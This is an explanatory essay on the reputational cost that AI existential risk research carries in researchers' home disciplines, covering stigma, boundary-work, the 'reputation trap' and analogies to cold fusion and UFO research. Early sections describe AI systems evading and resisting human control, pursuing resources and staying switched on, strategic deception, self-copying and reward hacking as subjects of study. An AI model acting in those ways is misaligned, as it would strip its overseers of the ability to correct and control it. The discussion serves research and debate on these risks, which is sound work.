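# The Reputational Cost of AI Existential Risk Work in Researchers' Home Disciplines

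## What AI existential risk work is and how academic reputations are made

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers in computer science, philosophy, economics, law and other fields study how likely that is and what might prevent it. Some of them report that studying it has lost them respect in their home discipline, the field that trained them, employs them and judges their work. Colleagues may see them as alarmists, as people who have read too much science fiction, or as allies of the philanthropists and technology companies that fund much of the research.

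### The claim that AI could escape human control

The core worry is a loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report. Loss of control could happen passively, if people hand over so many decisions that oversight becomes impractical, or actively, if a system evades and resists them. It would not necessarily cause extinction, and the possible outcomes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) include one in which people survive but no longer matter.

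Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), who want more AI existential risk work, reconstruct the classic argument in three steps in their history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. First, AI capabilities jump suddenly and produce a generally capable system that pursues goals and can overpower everyone else. Second, almost any goal it might have leads to catastrophe, because acquiring resources and staying switched on help with nearly every goal. Third, building it therefore ends in disaster unless its designers take great care. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, illustrated the second step with a machine whose only task is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops anyone who interferes. Capping the order at one million clips doesn't obviously help, since the machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly and so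 has a reason to keep counting, using ever more of the planet.

The argument has critics, including several within the field. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that slightly worse versions usually precede any new technology, which makes a sudden jump unlikely. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher in the field, criticised the inference from "most possible systems" to "the system people will build". Most combinations of open and shut windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, but engineers do not build planes that way. Burden and colleagues reply to Christiano that a slow disaster is also conceivable, with many systems gradually taking over the running of firms and governments while pursuing slightly wrong targets. They call the evidence on Garfinkel's point unclear, but still judge the argument at least plausible and cite an evaluation that put the chance of catastrophe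 by 2070 at 5%.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 recent empirical studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole capability and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. They covered systems only up to mid-2025, which they put a generation behind the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that evidence of AI systems' ability to undermine control is growing but current capabilities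 are not enough for a full loss of control. A competent scholar could read this evidence and either be worried or think that the worry goes well beyond the data.

### What the researchers do

Much of the work is technical. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers and users intend. Alignment researchers put a good deal of effort into working out how a person can check the output of a system that knows more than the person does. One proposal, called debate, has two language models argue for opposite answers while a human judges. Another splits a hard task into pieces small enough for a human to check. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Other researchers study control, meaning safeguards that would work even if a system's goals turned out to be wrong.

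Political scientists and lawyers work on governance, such as norms about which results a laboratory should publish. Philosophers ask what values a powerful system should have, and whether greater intelligence would bring better goals (Bostrom argued that it need not). Forecasters estimate when such systems might be built, for example by estimating the cost of training a model about as large as a human brain and when somebody will be able to afford it.

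Most AI existential risk work reads like ordinary research. A paper on interpretability is a machine learning paper, and Burden and colleagues note that tests of whether a system avoids damaging side effects are also useful to people who build self-driving cars. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also point out that many principles relevant to existential safety have present-day analogues. Researchers therefore often have some choice about whether to mention extinction, so the existential risk label can harm or help their reputation separately from the work.

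### How the subject reached universities from outside

The earliest versions of these ideas came from scientists with secure reputations. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 about machines that think and conceded that he had no very convincing arguments for his views. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, in an "intelligence explosion". These were side remarks by people known for other work, and they seem to have done little harm to their reputations. The tone had changed by 1993, when Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, warned of a "singularity" that could end in human extinction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later predicted it for 2045. Martin Rees, the British astrophysicist, placed the pair "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and likened belief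 in the singularity to belief in the Rapture.

Sustained work on AI existential risk began outside universities. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first to build a safe advanced AI and later to study the dangers of one. His readers gathered online, mainly on the forum LessWrong. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's leading researchers credit his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join the field. Academic hiring committees may find that influence hard to take seriously.

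Bostrom gave the subject a base in a university when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide public. Rees changed his mind, or at least his priorities, and in 2012 founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the philosopher Huw Price. Price later coined the term "reputation trap" for topics that scholars avoid because studying them damages a scholar's reputation. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016.

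The philosophers' concerns entered computer science as engineering problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned them into five such problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted. Engineers could work on reward hacking without an opinion about extinction, and many seem to have done so. As late as 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length, and they described much of the thinking about it as informally written. The field still had no independent conference a year later, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021).

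By then much of the activity had moved to companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind and to non-profit laboratories such as Redwood Research. Transformer gives practical reasons: the largest models cost far more than a university can spend, peer review takes months, and American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research. In 2023 David Krueger, the co-author of the 2020 agenda and now a professor in Montreal, reported why researchers outside academia said they avoided machine learning venues. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write papers for those venues, and had neither the time nor the desire to do so. Together, these reasons meant that a sceptical professor would rarely see the work in a form that professors are used to judging.

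### The movements around it

Colleagues who think badly of existential risk work often have a related movement or field in mind. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It began with causes such as malaria nets, and donors close to it now fund much of AI safety, the research community concerned with severe harms from advanced AI. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication it also funds. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another donor until the exchange collapsed in 2022.

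Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If people who might live in the future count morally, preventing extinction matters enormously, even when the risk of it is small. The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, and its members are interested in probability, decision-making and errors in human reasoning.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people drawn to these ideas have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They base this on the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. These sources are good evidence of how the community's institutions work, but they can't establish what any one researcher believes. Many people also study AI existential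 risk without belonging to any of the movements.

AI ethics is the research community concerned with fairness, accountability, labour, surveillance and other harms of AI systems already in use. It grew out of older traditions of research on how technology affects society, and has its own conferences. Its boundary with AI safety is unclear, partly because the word "safety" is imprecise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *What Is AI Safety?* that, on the simplest account, any project that aims to prevent harm from AI counts as AI safety, but that people and organisations in the field tend not to use the term so broadly.

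### Who judges an academic

An academic's reputation depends mostly on other people in the same field. Journal editors and conference chairs choose referees for their knowledge of the field, and hiring committees consist largely of members of the department with the vacancy. In the United States, a department typically votes on tenure, a permanent post, after about six years, and first asks senior scholars elsewhere in the discipline for letters about the candidate. Grant agencies also tend to recruit their panels by discipline. Doctoral students looking for a supervisor and colleagues looking for a co-author make informal judgments, influenced by the same gossip. A philosopher who takes up AI existential risk is still judged mostly by other philosophers, many of whom may never have read a paper on it.

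A committee with two hundred applications cannot read everything, so it judges candidates by where they have published, who wrote their recommendation letters and how their work sounds when summarized in one sentence.

Credit earned in the AI safety community does not easily count with a tenure committee. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, typically with good posts on LessWrong; the moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient. A post on the forum may reach every specialist and still count for nothing in a tenure file. This matters little to someone at a non-profit laboratory, so any reputational harm falls on researchers who want to stay in an academic discipline.

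### Disagreement, ordinary career risk and stigma

A cool reception can have quite different causes, and the researcher often can't easily tell which one applies.

Colleagues may think the argument is wrong. In *AI going rogue?*, a peer-reviewed article, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) examine the assumptions behind existential-risk reasoning and urge researchers to look less at the worst imaginable outcome and more at how societies embed AI. This is normal scholarly criticism and doesn't damage anyone's standing. Uuk and colleagues also found serious gaps in the evidence, although several of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.

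Moving to any new field also sets a researcher back. They publish less while learning, lose referees who know their old work, and apply to departments that have no post with the right title. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) found some friction of this kind when they surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about studies with human participants. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less, and many participants described tensions with mentors and institutions. This friction was about method, so it can be explained without reference to extinction risk. The respondents also already worked in the field, so the survey doesn't show how a sceptical department views them.

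Stigma is a loss of standing that attaches to a person because of a label, beyond any disagreement with the person's arguments. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off alignment, and the community around existential risk, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the feeling to suspicion of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Her comparison comes close to the definition, because people suspect the recruiter before they have considered the religion's claims. But both researchers work in machine learning, and both are describing other people's attitudes. Their remarks are a reason to look for stigma in an economics department, for example, but they don't show how much exists there.

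The boundary between disagreement and stigma is blurry, and reasonable people will draw it in different places. If a colleague reads the argument, finds it bad and concludes that its author has poor judgement, the author has lost standing for a reason that any discipline would accept. The same conclusion is harder to defend if the colleague has read nothing or extends it to the author's unrelated work. One test would be to send referees the same interpretability paper with one of two opening paragraphs, one about human extinction and the other about faulty medical software. If the extinction version scored lower across many referees, that would suggest a penalty for being associated with existential risk, though some of the gap might be honest disagreement with the paragraph.

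No published survey appears to have asked faculty outside machine learning how they regard colleagues who do AI existential risk work. The available evidence consists of testimony, surveys of neighbouring groups, and events that should have shifted opinion one way or the other, such as the FTX collapse and the public warnings that prominent scientists signed in 2023. We have to infer from this evidence how much of the reported reputational cost is stigma, and what makes it larger or smaller.

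## How colleagues' opinions turn into career costs

A colleague's low opinion does a researcher little harm until the colleague has a say in something the researcher needs. This happens often in universities, where the people who hold these opinions also referee papers, sit on hiring committees and choose co-authors. The damage usually starts with a label, which can then affect the researcher's associates and decisions about papers, jobs and grants. Researchers who expect this may pick another topic. No study appears to have measured the whole sequence for AI existential risk, but researchers have measured parts of it in other fields.

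### The label and the people near it

The standard account of stigma comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman's work in 1963. *Guilt by association* (Hussinger and Pellens, 2019) summarises a stigma as an undesirable, deeply discrediting attribute that disqualifies someone from full social acceptance. The attribute can be a physical trait or a professional activity, so a research topic may qualify. Later sociologists divided the process into labelling, stereotyping, separation, loss of status and discrimination. Suppose an economist publishes an article on human extinction from AI. Colleagues call her a doomer, assume she is credulous about other things too, and start to talk about her as a former economist. She loses status when they stop inviting her to seminars, and faces discrimination when one of them marks down her unrelated paper on wages.

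Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls terms such as "crank", "crackpot" and "pseudoscience" epistemic slurs. They have some descriptive content, but they also present the person as contemptible, not just mistaken. Price adds that people who could not follow the scientific argument can easily repeat the word, so a slur can spread much further than a criticism.

Goffman used the term "courtesy stigma" for the discredit that falls on people connected to a stigmatised person. Onlookers tend to assume that people choose their associates and can fairly be judged by them, but the discredit also reaches people who had no choice. Hussinger and Pellens cite research finding that, during the Red Scare, Hollywood actors who had worked with somebody later blacklisted were less likely to get film roles.

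Hussinger and Pellens looked for the same effect in biomedical science. They studied scientists who had earlier worked with someone found guilty of misconduct in a US Office of Research Integrity investigation between 1993 and 2008, but who had no connection with the fraud. After the scandal, these collaborators received 8–9% fewer citations than a control group of collaborators of equally eminent but honest scientists. The pair told Retraction Watch, in *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?* (2017), that the result is causal only if one accepts the assumptions of their statistical models.

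This is good evidence that discredit can spread to innocent people, but a poor guide to how much would reach a scholar of AI risk. Worrying about extinction does not break a rule that every scientist accepts, as fraud does, and scientists do seem to care about the difference. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, found that eminent scientists suffered more than their less distinguished peers after retractions for fraud or misconduct, but found no detectable difference after honest mistakes. In the journal version, *The career effects of scandal* (2017), citations to the retracted authors' earlier, sound articles fell by 10% on average. A researcher who turns out to be wrong about AI has only made a mistake, so these figures probably overstate the penalty. On the other hand, the past collaborators in the misconduct cases did not know they were working with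 a cheat, whereas a philosopher who takes a job at an existential risk institute makes an open choice that colleagues can hold against her.

Close colleagues may be the first to distance themselves. 190 Research Blog's *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct* describes a study of 210 American scientists who faced public allegations of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. Other researchers cited the scientists' earlier work less after the allegations, and the closest people in their co-authorship networks, especially men, cut their citations most. These people may have had the most to lose from seeming loyal, but they may also have known more about the allegations.

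### Deciding who is a scientist

Some labels go further and put a person outside the discipline altogether. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term "boundary-work" for how scientists attribute selected characteristics to science, such as particular methods or values, to build a social boundary that marks other intellectual activities as "non-science". He observed that people routinely separate science from non-science without resolving the philosophical question of what distinguishes them, and that careers and money depend on these decisions. For example, schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics.

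Gieryn's first example is John Tyndall, who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and campaigned for public support of science. He competed with the Church, which had authority over education and the explanation of nature, and with engineers, who had built steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists. Gieryn argues that scientists in this position can describe science as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, and pick whichever description best supports their claim to authority. Critics of AI existential risk work have the same freedom. A computer scientist can object that the subject has too few experiments, and a philosopher can object that it is really engineering.

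There are two reasons for caution in applying this to AI risk. First, Gieryn studied what scientists told the public and politicians, so his account fits a newspaper column better than a closed committee meeting. Second, boundary-work isn't necessarily unfair. Tyndall was arguing with clergymen who credited national prayer with curing a prince of typhoid, and few scientists today would side with the clergymen. Showing that colleagues are doing boundary-work therefore explains how they are excluding someone but doesn't settle whether they should.

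### From an opinion to a decision

Price collected examples of such decisions from the history of cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear fusion near room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists came to regard the subject as a disgrace. When two senior Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism for a later, similar claim, they reported that a journal's editors declined to send the paper to referees. Price, a philosopher, wrote sympathetically about the field. A science journalist suggested his essay for an annual collection of Australian science writing, but a physicist on the committee vetoed it. Both accounts come from the people whose work was rejected. Editors turn down many papers without review, and the physicist may just have thought the essay was bad.

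The anthology shows why procedure matters, since one opponent on a committee was enough. As an invented example, suppose that 15% of potential hiring panelists would block any candidate who works on AI existential risk, and that a university picks five panelists at random. The chance that none of the five is a blocker is 0.85⁵, or 44%, so 56% of panels would contain at least one. If a single objection can sink a candidate, more than half of panels could reject these candidates even though only 15% of potential panelists oppose them. Adding members to make the panel fairer increases the risk, because a panel of ten would contain at least one blocker 80% of the time.

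Under a majority vote, the blockers would need three of the five seats, which they get less than 3% of the time.

Averaged scores fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a blocker gives the candidate 4 out of 10 and everyone else on the panel gives 8. One blocker pulls the average down to 7.2, and two pull it down to 6.4. If the nearest rival has 7.0, the candidate still wins with one blocker but loses with two or more, which has a chance of about 16%. If the rival has 7.5, one blocker is enough for the candidate to lose, and the chance of that is again 56%. Averaging therefore protects a candidate who is well ahead but does little for one in a close race, and competition for posts and grants is often close.

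The 15% figure is made up, and real panels are not chosen at random. A tactful chair may leave a hostile colleague off the panel. Hostility may also cluster in certain departments, which hurts some people more than others. A postdoctoral researcher who applies to thirty universities can be blocked at half of them and still get a job, but a tenure candidate depends on a single decision by one department.

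The closest thing to a measured figure comes from a survey about research on UFOs, which the US government now calls unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). Live Science's *The government is very serious about UFOs* (2026) reports that in 2024 roughly 28% of surveyed faculty said they might vote against a colleague's tenure case for doing UAP research, even when they thought the topic worth studying. If all of them did, a random panel of five would have at least one such vote 81% of the time. But "might vote against" is much weaker than "would block", and the article's author does UAP research himself and wants universities to support it. UFOs also have a worse reputation than AI risk, so 28% is probably too high an estimate for AI risk work in most departments. The more useful finding may be that some faculty would punish a colleague for studying something they consider worthwhile, possibly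 to protect the department from what they expect other people to think.

### Staying away in advance

Researchers can change their behaviour even when they suffer no penalty. In 2003 a Republican congressman narrowly lost a vote to cancel five grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), most for research on sexual behaviour. A few months later a congressional staffer sent the agency, apparently by accident, a list of more than 250 grants on similar subjects held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later claimed to have written the list. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant and withdrew no money.

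Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers involved and then surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied. About half (51%) said they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of grant applications, including "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one explained. About a quarter (24%) changed the research itself. Most of these dropped studies or decided not to renew them, and the rest reframed their work to look less sensitive. Four people made career changes that they blamed on the controversy, and one of them left academic research.

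Not everybody was frightened. Ten per cent felt pride when they learned they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. But Kempner found that even those who had become more committed censored themselves. She found no difference in seniority, gender or discipline between the people who censored themselves and the people the episode had emboldened, although with 82 respondents she could easily have missed one.

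The study has no comparison group, and half of the people on the list did not answer. Its setting also differs from AI existential risk because the hostility came from politicians, while scientific colleagues and the funding agency supported the researchers. Someone who works on AI risk in a sceptical department may face the reverse, with colleagues who disapprove and private donors who are keen to pay. The rewording is the part that seems likely to carry over. An alignment researcher loses little by describing the same project as work on reliability and leaving out extinction, and the NIH researchers did much the same even though none had lost a grant.

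The UAP surveys give a rough idea of how far private interest can exceed visible work. Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell sent a questionnaire to nearly 40,000 tenured and tenure-track faculty in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities (University of Virginia, *Despite Stigma, UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They've Had Strange Sightings*, 2023). About 4%, or 1,549 people, answered. One recipient wrote back, "Tenure might be tricky for you – good luck." Of the 1,460 people in the published analysis, 37% reported some interest in doing UAP research (Scimex, *Is it time for scientists to look closer at mysterious things*), but fewer than 1% had ever done any, according to Live Science.

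With a response rate of 4%, the 37% is nearly useless as an estimate for all faculty, since curious people were surely more likely to reply and many recipients took the email for spam. The gap between interest and activity among those who replied is harder to dismiss. Live Science attributes it partly to fear of ridicule and lost funding. A lack of money also explains some of it, because respondents to the same surveys indicated that competitive grants would do more than anything else to get faculty involved. AI existential risk has had generous private donors for years, so a lack of grants should keep fewer researchers from working on it.

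*Unidentified aerial phenomena observations reported by almost one fifth of academic survey* (2023) also reports that respondents would be more willing to take part in UAP research if people they considered reputable in their own field did so. If everyone waits for somebody reputable to go first, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a department privately hold a view and wrongly believe that few others do. Each person's silence then looks to the others like disapproval. This would explain the UAP results, but so would a correct belief that most colleagues are hostile. To distinguish the two, a survey would have to ask the same people both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think. If 40% of a philosophy department privately took AI risk seriously and the average member guessed 10%, people would be staying silent because of a mistaken belief,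 and publishing the result might be enough to end the silence.

### The reputation trap

Price began thinking about these effects while planning the Cambridge centre in 2012. He told Martin Rees that some of the topics they wanted to study had a poor reputation and seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. They decided the centre could use Cambridge's name as a "reputational counterweight" to help work out which neglected risks deserved attention.

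Price later used cold fusion to explain how a bad reputation sustains itself. People outside a discredited field avoid it because taking it seriously could damage their own reputations. People inside it already look disreputable, so their colleagues discount their evidence. Price calls this a reputation trap. He thinks the reasoning behind it is circular in the case of cold fusion, because scientists ignore new positive results on the grounds that the field is pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because replications failed in 1989. He also describes a "meta trap", in which people lose standing for asking whether the reputational barriers are too high.

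The trap does not stop all research, however. Google spent about $10 million on a cold fusion programme with several universities, and a US Navy laboratory later reopened the question. Carl Gotzmer, the laboratory's chief scientist, said that others who had tried it considered it "a career ender", but his team decided that a government laboratory had somewhat more freedom. The work therefore continued partly in places where a bad reputation among professors mattered less. AI existential risk research also grew up largely outside universities, although the cost of training large models is enough to explain some of that.

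### Whether the penalty is deserved

Price argues against reputation traps on the grounds that scientists may lose far more by dismissing a true warning than by taking a false one seriously, which wastes some time and money. He follows the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares an emergency room, which admits many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, with a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price suggested that a 5% chance of being right should be enough for cold fusion to get serious attention, because dismissing it could mean losing a source of clean energy.

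*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) applies the argument to AI. Price wrote it after a dismissive editorial in *Nature*, to which he and a co-author had already replied. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price offers that rate as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk for a technology that could kill everyone. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Price concludes that dismissing the worry requires a much higher standard of proof than investigating it.

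The biologist Jerry Coyne had already rejected the cold fusion version of this argument in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Scientists had rushed to replicate the 1989 result and failed. No one had detected the gamma rays he expected fusion to produce, and the claim conflicted with theory. He thought these problems and the field's "crankish atmosphere" explained its low standing without any trap. He also argued that scientists had no reason to stay away, because the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. He added that people who wrongly think they are Galileo vastly outnumber the ignored Galileos.

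Coyne's judgement of the evidence has held up better than Price's. Price had bet several critics, at long odds, that one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of a working device within three years. Three physicists judged the bet and decided against him in 2019, after he had conceded that there was evidence of dishonesty in one inventor's business dealings. Google's researchers found no sign of the effect either. But Price's argument needed only a small chance that the field was on to something, and the judges were more sympathetic to that claim. The failed search was also not a complete waste, because Google's programme produced useful results about metals that absorb hydrogen.

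A harder problem for Price is that the low bar applies to one claim at a time. A reader replying to Coyne's post pointed out that there are always more research ideas than money, so funders have to weigh the chance of success as well as the potential benefit. If a big enough disaster can make up for any improbability, the rule rewards whoever describes the biggest disaster. Price needs a minimum probability below which a claim gets no attention, and whoever estimates whether a claim meets it will probably rely on reputation. The size of the disaster also matters only if studying it now would reduce the risk, and a sceptic can accept that advanced AI might be dangerous but doubt that a philosophy paper written today will help.

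Coyne's point about the Nobel Prize applies to cold fusion but not to warnings about AI. One clean, repeatable experiment would vindicate a cold fusion researcher and make her famous. Nobody can run an experiment to confirm that AI would cause human extinction, and someone who helps to prevent it may never be able to show that it would have happened. Researchers can earn credit for smaller results, such as showing that a model deceives its users, but they have much less incentive to rescue a discredited field when they can't safely test its central claim.

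Price and Coyne are mostly arguing about how much attention an idea deserves, whereas a career penalty is a judgement about a person. Coyne is defending the kind of filter a grant panel applies when it ranks a proposal on AI extinction below forty others because the evidence is thin. That ranking gives nobody a reason to trust the applicant's other work less. But Coyne's post moves from judging the idea to judging the person when he notes that the Templeton World Charity Foundation had supported Price's work and speculates about the foundation's motives. He describes the foundation as a more openly religious part of the investor John Templeton's legacy. The source of the money may be a fair reason to read an argument more carefully, but it is not evidence about whether cold fusion works.

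The best defence of judging the person rather than the work is that busy people need shortcuts. Hussinger and Pellens think it is rational for scientists to rely on reputation, because nobody can check every result, but they still call the treatment of innocent collaborators wasteful because it makes scientists ignore sound work. Judging people for working on AI risk could be rational and wasteful in the same way. If careless people were more likely to take up the subject, a hurried committee would learn something from seeing it on a CV. But careful people who know this will avoid the subject or disguise their interest in it, which makes those who remain look worse on average and seems to confirm the committee's judgment.

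## The charge of alarmism and science fiction

Two familiar charges against people who worry about AI extinction are alarmism and mistaking science fiction for a forecast. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than thirty variations, including "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies", "crypto-religious" and "nerd Apocalypse". Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks the danger is grave, also labels his opponents, calling the most dismissive critics "deniers", a word borrowed from the climate change debate. His list comes from one side of the dispute and doesn't show how often critics use these terms or whether anyone uses them in hiring meetings.

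### Where the charge comes from

Films helped link AI risk with science fiction. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew, and in the *Terminator* series a military network, Skynet, starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. The academic argument doesn't depend on a hostile machine. In a talk at Stanford, Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher there who interviewed AI researchers about these risks, compared the danger to people stepping on ants because the ants are in the way. But interviewees commonly complained about how the public sees AI, especially about references to *Terminator*, and a colleague who brings up human extinction can sound as if they got the idea from a film.

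AI's own record of failed promises probably matters more to people in the field. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for *New Scientist*, Krueger argues that by 2012 most AI researchers had lived through several cycles of failed hype and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, working instead on narrower problems such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, he says, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. Krueger knew the arguments about extinction before 2012 but assumed that his colleagues had good reasons for not worrying. It took him ten years in the field to conclude that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. A lawyer or an economist deciding whether to take a colleague's AI risk work seriously will tend to defer to AI researchers in the same way, with less chance to find out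 their reasons.

In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for the field, considered whether people might lose control of computer intelligence. Yampolskiy quotes its conclusion that the experts were "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The description was partly fair, since Vernor Vinge, who had warned of this possibility, also wrote science fiction. But the panel also reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion, which came from Good, a statistician. Attributing that idea to science-fiction authors is a good example of what Gieryn meant by boundary-work.

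The arguments also concern machines that nobody has built, and Krueger notes that people often dismiss such arguments because no safe experiment could settle the matter. Some researchers in the Stanford interviews objected more carefully that nobody can predict how a system will fail until it is closer to existing. Gates had some sympathy with this, because someone who worried about AI in the 1950s, knowing nothing of today's methods, could hardly have made much progress on the problem. This objection isn't a charge of alarmism, since a person can hold it and still think the danger is real, but it may also lead a reviewer to vote against a grant.

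Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, compares the charge of alarmism to his own scepticism when someone tells him that nuclear power plants or the overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation. He is sceptical mostly because he can't think of a detailed mechanism that leads to extinction. People who have never heard how an AI system might cause extinction are in the same position, and they conclude that the speaker wants attention or doesn't do serious research.

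Stating a probability can make the impression worse. People in AI safety often give their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's figure of below 1%. A physicist who sees two computer scientists disagree by a factor of a hundred may reasonably decide that neither number measures anything. Hobbhahn found that listeners sometimes thought he was "Pascal's mugging" them, a reference to a philosophical puzzle in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying. Price's calculation of expected deaths uses similar arithmetic, and many people distrust it even when they can't say what is wrong with it.

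The place of publication adds to the suspicion. Much of the discussion happens on LessWrong, which also hosts posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", according to Transformer, and whose users have at times endorsed unsubstantiated claims, such as that AIs might make decisions based on what other, imagined AIs would do. An academic who follows a link to a careful post on alignment will soon come across these other posts. Krueger wrote on the forum that some established academics conclude its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little but feel very sure.

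Hobbhahn noticed that doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even preprints that no referee had seen. Judging an argument by its format is crude, but an author can meet that standard fairly easily by writing the argument up as a paper. The researchers who told Krueger they were too busy to do so were giving up credibility they could have had.

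### What academics said in conversation

Hobbhahn was a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, when he wrote his account. He counted between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, including short chats, talks and group meetings, mostly with other PhD students. Some took place beside his poster, "AI safety introduction—questions welcome", at two events for machine learning PhD students with about 150 and 200 participants.

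Most people were more open than he had expected. They were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with extinction, and more likely to be interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how to understand or control a system. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, and postdocs and professors the most dismissive. He suggests three possible reasons. Senior people's status depends on the field they already work in, he was junior to them, and they had watched AI disappoint for years. The last reason reflects experience rather than prejudice. He warns readers not to make much of the pattern, since he had talked to only a handful of professors and some of them were intrigued.

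The PhD students thought they might not be able to publish work on AI safety, and that other academics might see it as "not serious" or "too abstract". Hobbhahn wrote that they often cared most about finding a way to combine AI safety with an academic career.

This is one man's recollection of conversations that he didn't record or score. Students who walk up to a poster inviting questions about AI safety are already curious. His pitch also changed over several years, as he gained seniority and language models improved, so he couldn't have separated the effect of the opening line from everything else. And he observed interest, which commits the listener to nothing. He thinks it matters anyway because the people he talked to will later referee papers and award grants. He suspected that whether they found the field reasonable or "alarmist, sci-fi, billionaire-driven BS" made a bigger difference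 than he had first thought.

A reader who had discussed AI safety with some 30 to 50 faculty members, and had taught it mainly to psychology students, reported similar experiences and added that which arguments worked depended partly on the listener's politics. Left-leaning academics often responded better to talk of algorithmic bias, unemployment and concentrated power. Conservatives were often surprisingly receptive to extinction arguments, and the reader thought this was because they tend to see civilisation as fragile. This is about the only testimony here from outside machine learning, and it suggests that opening with extinction can work with some audiences.

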